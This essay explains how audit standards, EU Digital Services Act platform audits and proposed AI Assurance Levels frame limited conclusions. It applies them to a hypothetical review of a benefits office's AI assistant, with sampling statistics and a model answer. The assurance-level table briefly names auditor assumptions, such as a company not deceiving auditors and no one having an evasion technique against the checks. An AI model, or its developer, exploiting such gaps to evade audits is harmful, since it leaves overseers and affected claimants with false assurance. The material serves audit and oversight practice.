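| What the auditor found | Conclusion | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| No material problem, after work for reasonable assurance | Unmodified | "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" |
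| No material problem, after work for limited assurance | Unmodified | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity has not complied |
| A material problem, or a gap in the evidence, with confined effects | Qualified | Either sentence above, with "except for" and the matter concerned |
| A material problem with pervasive effects | Adverse | The firm's statement "does not present fairly" its compliance |
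| A gap in the evidence with possibly pervasive effects | Disclaimer | "we do not express a conclusion" |

Effects are pervasive if they reach beyond particular parts of the subject, could cover a large share of it, or are fundamental to users' understanding.

Even an auditor who barely looked could write that nothing had come to their attention. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to describe the work done and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The auditor may also list checks they did not make but readers might have expected. If the auditor finds a sign of a material problem, they must investigate until they can tell whether the problem is real.

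Limited assurance describes only the strength of a conclusion, while a limited answer may also be narrow in scope or short-lived. An auditor could have reasonable assurance about the emails sent in March and still give a limited answer, because the answer covers only March. The standard allows separate conclusions on different parts of a subject, each with its own strength. The same forms appear in the board's newer standard for sustainability reports. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a limited assurance report that disclaims any conclusion.

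### When a firm withholds evidence

An auditor who can't obtain a record first looks for another way to establish the same fact. If there is none, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law permits. The choice depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. If the email firm had lost its delivery log for one hour in March, the auditor might approve the month "except for" that hour. If the firm had no delivery log at all, the auditor would have to decline to give a conclusion. A qualified conclusion is a supported finding on a narrower claim, and it states what it excludes.

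These options apply whether the firm refused to hand over a record or lost it, but a refusal should also make the auditor reconsider the risks of the job. If the client's proposed terms would leave the auditor unable to reach any conclusion, the IAASB forbids accepting the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. A client can't switch to limited assurance because there isn't enough evidence for the stronger conclusion. An auditor who has found a material problem and also lacks some records must describe both.

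In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues go further, at least in their wording, by calling for auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. A refusal, like other missing evidence, may lower the stakeholder's confidence, but it leaves the finding undecidable.

### Four levels for AI companies

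Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below, so the auditor has to take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with word probabilities and written reasoning; a little internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Yes, and early pilots had taken place |
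| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Not yet; expected by mid-2026 with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No; possibly early 2027 |
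| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, tests of hardware, inspections at short notice | Nobody has an evasion technique, or knows a flaw in trusted cryptography, that the designers of the checks do not | No; possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their rough cost estimates start at $300,000 for the first level and reach several million dollars a year for the top two. Few buyers of a single product could afford that. But the column of assumptions is useful in a review of any size, because it shows stakeholders what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

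An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises an AAL-2 audit without its conclusions has disclosed how thorough the audit was, but not what it found. The names could also mislead, because AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit.

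### The dispute over "reasonable assurance"

In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) object that reasonable assurance has no firm definition. They cite Gow and Kells, historians of the large accounting firms, who argue that such terms "border on nonsense" by design. Terzis and colleagues also quote an Australian definition of limited assurance, which closely resembles the one in ISAE 3000, and say it makes little sense to them.

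The standard partly supports this criticism. IAASB says that the level of assurance can't ordinarily be expressed as a number, and that limited assurance ranges from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance. A reader who sees only the label "limited assurance" therefore learns little, but a reviewer can add details such as an upper limit on an error rate or a list of the records examined.

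The definition matters in European law because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year, to a standard of reasonable assurance. According to Terzis and colleagues, Google objected during consultation that auditors would apply the standard inconsistently because the field was new. Booking.com argued that other sectors generally reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative subjects. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* reports that the final rules kept the standard anyway. The audit firm Forvis Mazars had suggested delaying one requirement until the second round of audits, when platforms and auditors would share an understanding of the criteria.

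The first reports appeared in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms, so the auditors were not simply approving everything. But Google had some reason to worry about consistency. KPMG found that 17 of the reports followed ISAE 3000, and that it was unclear which standard the auditors of Wikimedia and X had used. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that auditors found every platform compliant with the duty to disclose influencer marketing, although they seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with different rigour.

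Some auditors also declined to give conclusions on important subjects. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that EY gave none on 14 of Facebook's obligations. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating and might hold contrary evidence, though it also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. An open investigation is a good reason for caution but a weak reason to withhold a conclusion, because EY could have reported what Facebook's own records showed and named the investigation as a limitation. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported seeing no evidence that X had carried them out robustly.

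EY's report on YouTube also gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of its algorithms. Holznagel calls this a white flag, because the risks from recommendation algorithms are one of the main things the DSA was meant to address. Terzis and colleagues had warned of a similar outcome. They predicted that auditors would avoid the hardest social questions by using Article 37(5), which lets them leave out elements they could not audit if they explain why. Even if auditors properly disclose each omission, the omissions together can leave a report that gives reasonable assurance about everything except what its readers most want to know.

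### Five premises

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to answer caseworkers' questions about the rules and draft letters to claimants. The manager wants to know whether caseworkers may act on its answers without looking up the rules. The firm that built and operates the assistant makes three claims. The first is that fewer than 2% of answers contain a material error, meaning one that would change whether a claimant gets a benefit, how much, or by what deadline. The second is that a caseworker reviews every letter before it goes out. The third is that the assistant uses current rules, because the firm loads every change within five working days.

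An outside reviewer examines October 2026, using the office's logs but without access to the model.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of answers contain a material error | Specialists found four in 600 answers drawn at random from 12,000, for a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% | Supported |
| A caseworker reviews every letter | The office's sign-off log, which has no gaps, contains no review for three of 1,200 letters sent | Contradicted |
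| The assistant uses current rules | No rule changed in October, and the operator would not release its update records | Undecidable |

A limited answer to the manager's question is justified if five premises hold:

1. The answer says no more than the findings entail.
2. The tests would probably have exposed a failure within the answer's scope.
3. The answer names the assumptions taken on the operator's word, and they are plausible.
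4. The tested conditions match those of use.
5. The remaining uncertainty is tolerable for the decision.

#### The findings entail the answer

Combining findings is the easiest way to make the first premise false. The manager would make this mistake by multiplying the 1.5% limit by the share of letters that nobody reviewed, and concluding that only about one letter in 27,000 goes out both wrong and unreviewed. The 1.5% applies to answers, and nobody measured errors in letters. The calculation also leaves out errors that caseworkers miss in the letters they review.

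Reynolds advises against merging different kinds of result into a single score. Each finding should keep its own status and limit. An amber rating for the assistant would not show the manager which task was safe. The reviewer should report both that the claim about letters is false and that caseworkers reviewed 99.75% of the letters. The three exceptions are important despite being few, because they show that the system can send a letter before anyone has read it.

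A sample can't establish an error rate with certainty, so the answer has to include the uncertainty. For example, reviewers can write "The sample supports an error rate below 2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.5%", but "The error rate is below 2%" would overstate the evidence.

#### The tests could have exposed a failure

If an assistant made material errors in exactly 2% of its answers, a sample of 600 would contain four or fewer such answers only about 0.7% of the time. The test was therefore very likely to expose an error rate that high. A sample of 100 answers with no material errors would have been weaker evidence, because an assistant with a 2% error rate would produce that result 13% of the time.

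The specialists may miss some errors, and if they miss about a quarter, the upper limit rises above 2%. The reviewer can check how many they miss by slipping answers with known errors into the pile. If the specialists catch 48 of 50, their miss rate is comfortably below a quarter.

The check on letters also satisfies this premise, since the reviewer compared every letter with a complete log. The claim about current rules doesn't satisfy it, because a month without rule changes looks the same whether the operator loads changes in five days or five months. The accurate answers in October are therefore no evidence that the operator loads changes promptly.

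This premise covers only failures common enough to turn up among 600 answers.

#### The assumptions are named and plausible

The reviewer took the operator's word that the log contained every answer given in October and that the same version ran all month. The answer should state both assumptions, and the reviewer should also consider whether the operator would gain from a false statement and whether anyone would notice. The office can test the first assumption by searching the log for 50 answers that caseworkers copied into their case notes. The second is harder to check without the operator's help.

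The IAASB requires auditors to ask for a signed statement that the firm has supplied all the relevant information it knows of. The auditor then considers whether that statement fits the other evidence and whether the people who made it were likely to know. Having to sign gives people a reason to check the statement first, though it may still be false.

Reviewers can still name only the assumptions they notice. Someone reviewing Anthropic's biological-weapons filters in 2025 could easily have assumed, without writing it down, that the filters also ran on the human feedback platforms.

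#### The conditions match

The reviewer sampled real answers the assistant gave caseworkers, so the test conditions match the office's ordinary use in October. Those conditions would change if the office put the assistant on its public website, where claimants would ask different questions and might not notice an odd reply.

An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. Suppose 60 of the sampled questions concerned self-employed claimants, and three of the four errors were among them. The error rate for that group would be 5%, with an upper limit of about 12%. The pattern could be chance, since the reviewer noticed it only after seeing the errors. But a caseworker who deals mainly with self-employed people shouldn't rely on the overall rate.

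The match between past and future is the hardest to defend. An auditor's conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, and the IAASB says the auditor gives no conclusion about whether the process will continue to work. But the manager's decision is entirely about the future. Any answer that lets caseworkers use the assistant in December also depends on the assumption that nothing important has changed since October, so it needs an expiry date.

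#### The decision can bear the uncertainty

At 12,000 answers a month, the sample's error rate would mean about 80 material errors, and the upper limit about 180. The reviewer can report these numbers, but the manager has to judge whether that many errors is acceptable. That might be acceptable if a caseworker is giving general advice and someone will check the claim before any money is paid. It is much harder to accept if the office is about to stop a benefit that pays someone's rent.

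Whether the assistant is worth using also depends on how accurate caseworkers are without it. If caseworkers who look up the rules themselves make material errors 3% of the time, the assistant is probably an improvement, but if they do so 0.5% of the time, it may well make things worse. The office may never have measured this rate. It also has to decide whose tolerance for error counts, since the manager gains from faster work while mistakes mostly harm claimants. Claimants' representatives might accept a different error rate than the manager would.

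### Narrowing a claim until it passes

A firm could satisfy the first four premises by narrowing its claim. Suppose its assistant makes errors in 3% of its answers on every topic, and the firm tests 100 answers on each of 20 topics and publishes only the best result. The firm has a 62% chance of finding at least one topic with no errors in the test, which it could then advertise as a perfect score.

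In the benefits case, the operator might likewise see where the errors were and then propose leaving out self-employed claimants. This would reduce the result to one error in 540 answers and the upper limit to about 0.9%. The reviewer should reject that figure, because an exclusion chosen after seeing the results should not improve a system's score. The reviewer can still advise caseworkers not to use the assistant for those claimants.

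Firms can also narrow a claim through its definitions. Holznagel found that EY audited Facebook against the text of the DSA, supplemented by Facebook's own definitions, and let Meta, Facebook's owner, interpret ambiguous terms. The DSA requires platforms to act against people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook's threshold started at seven infringements in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block in the country concerned. An auditor who accepts that definition is testing whether Facebook follows its own rule.

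DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X replaced FTI Consulting, whose opinions had been relatively critical, with BDO for the second round of audits. The audit report published by X (2025) makes the company responsible for selecting and interpreting the requirements and for developing benchmarks. Terzis and colleagues note that an auditor with reservations about a platform's benchmarks can still give an opinion that is "positive with comments".

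ISAE 3000 offers some protection against this. An auditor may examine only one part of a subject, but should consider whether that part meets users' needs and whether the firm is leaving out more important activities with worse results. Criteria written for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report. The IAASB also considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users helped choose the criteria. These protections depend on the judgement of an auditor whom the firm usually pays.

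When a firm narrows its claim, a stakeholder can narrow the permitted use to match. If the claim covers only questions about housing benefit, caseworkers may rely on the assistant only for those questions. Narrowing then does little harm, because the firm gives up approved uses in exchange for an easier test. If the narrowed claim can't support any useful decision, the reviewer should tell the manager that the claim passed but the question remains unanswered.

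### Readers who ignore the limits

Even a carefully limited answer can mislead people who remember the "yes" but forget its limits. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists mismatched expectations about what audits assure among the difficulties of AI auditing. A report's layout can make this worse. EY's statement that it gave no assurance on YouTube's algorithms is on page 7 of its report, in a subsection on inherent limitations.

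The IAASB does not let auditors report a conclusion orally or with a symbol unless a written report is also readily available. If a law prescribes wording that users might misunderstand, and no explanation could prevent this, the auditor must refuse the work unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. These rules make the conclusion's limits available to readers but don't ensure that they read them.

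Limits are probably easier to follow when they are written as instructions, in the same sentence as the permission. A caseworker can act on "look up the rule before stopping a benefit" more easily than on "the upper confidence limit is 1.5%". The office could also enforce some limits through software, such as by blocking the assistant from answering questions about self-employed claimants and switching it off on the expiry date.

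If the reviewer expects people to ignore a limit, the fifth premise should account for that. Suppose caseworkers are so busy that they will use the assistant to stop benefits regardless of the report. The manager should then ask whether the uncertainty is tolerable for that use, and it probably isn't. Approval should therefore depend on the block working. If the reviewer instead refused to give any answer, the office might keep using the assistant with even less guidance.

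### Setting the expiry date

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor has no duty to keep checking after signing a report, but must respond if facts emerge later that might have changed it. Brundage and colleagues think AI changes too quickly for this. They want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of those conditions changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

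Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, followed by assurance about surrounding systems such as logging and access controls, and then assurance about governance. An answer that depends on several findings should expire when the first of them does. In the benefits case, the error rate is likely to go out of date first. If the operator plans to release a new version on 1 February 2027, the answer should expire no later than 31 January.

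The answer should expire sooner if the model or its settings change. It should also expire sooner if the benefit rules change, because the claim about current rules is undecidable.

The office can also monitor for unannounced changes. Suppose it checks 50 random answers a month and suspends use if three or more contain a material error. With a true error rate of 1.5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the check would have a 46% chance of catching it in any one month and an 84% chance within three months. The check is therefore useful for detecting a large increase in errors but poor at detecting a small one.

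### The wording of the answer

The reviewer could give the manager this answer, dated 16 November 2026:

> Caseworkers may use the assistant for general advice about benefit rules until 31 January 2027, but they must look up the rule before refusing, reducing or stopping a benefit. They should not use it for questions about self-employed claimants. We checked a random sample of 600 of the 12,000 answers given in October and found four material errors, three of them about self-employed claimants. The 95% upper limit is about 1.5%, which supports the operator's claim that fewer than 2% of answers contain a material error. The operator's claim that a caseworker reviews every letter is false, because three of the 1,200 letters sent in October went out without a review. The office should block the sending of any letter that no caseworker has signed off. We could not determine whether the operator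 loads rule changes promptly, because no rule changed in October and the operator declined to show us its update records. We had no access to the model, and we relied on the operator's statements that the log was complete and that one version ran throughout October. We found 50 answers from case notes in the log, but could not check the version. We did not test the accuracy of letters or the assistant's use by the public. This answer ends early if the operator changes the model, its settings or the software connected to it, if the office opens the assistant to the public, or if a monthly check of 50 answers finds three or more material errors. If a benefit rule changes, the answer ends at once for questions about that benefit. Caseworkers should then look up the rules themselves until a reviewer has tested the assistant again.

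The reviewer has not called this reasonable or limited assurance. The IAASB allows auditors to claim compliance with ISAE 3000 only if they have met all its relevant requirements, including those on ethics and quality control. The manager also learns more from the sample size and the error limit than from either term.

The operator can improve part of the answer without another accuracy test. The reviewer might let caseworkers resume using the assistant five working days after a rule change if the operator released update records showing that it had loaded earlier changes within five days, and if the office could match those records to answers given at the time. The rest of the answer, including the expiry date, would stay the same.
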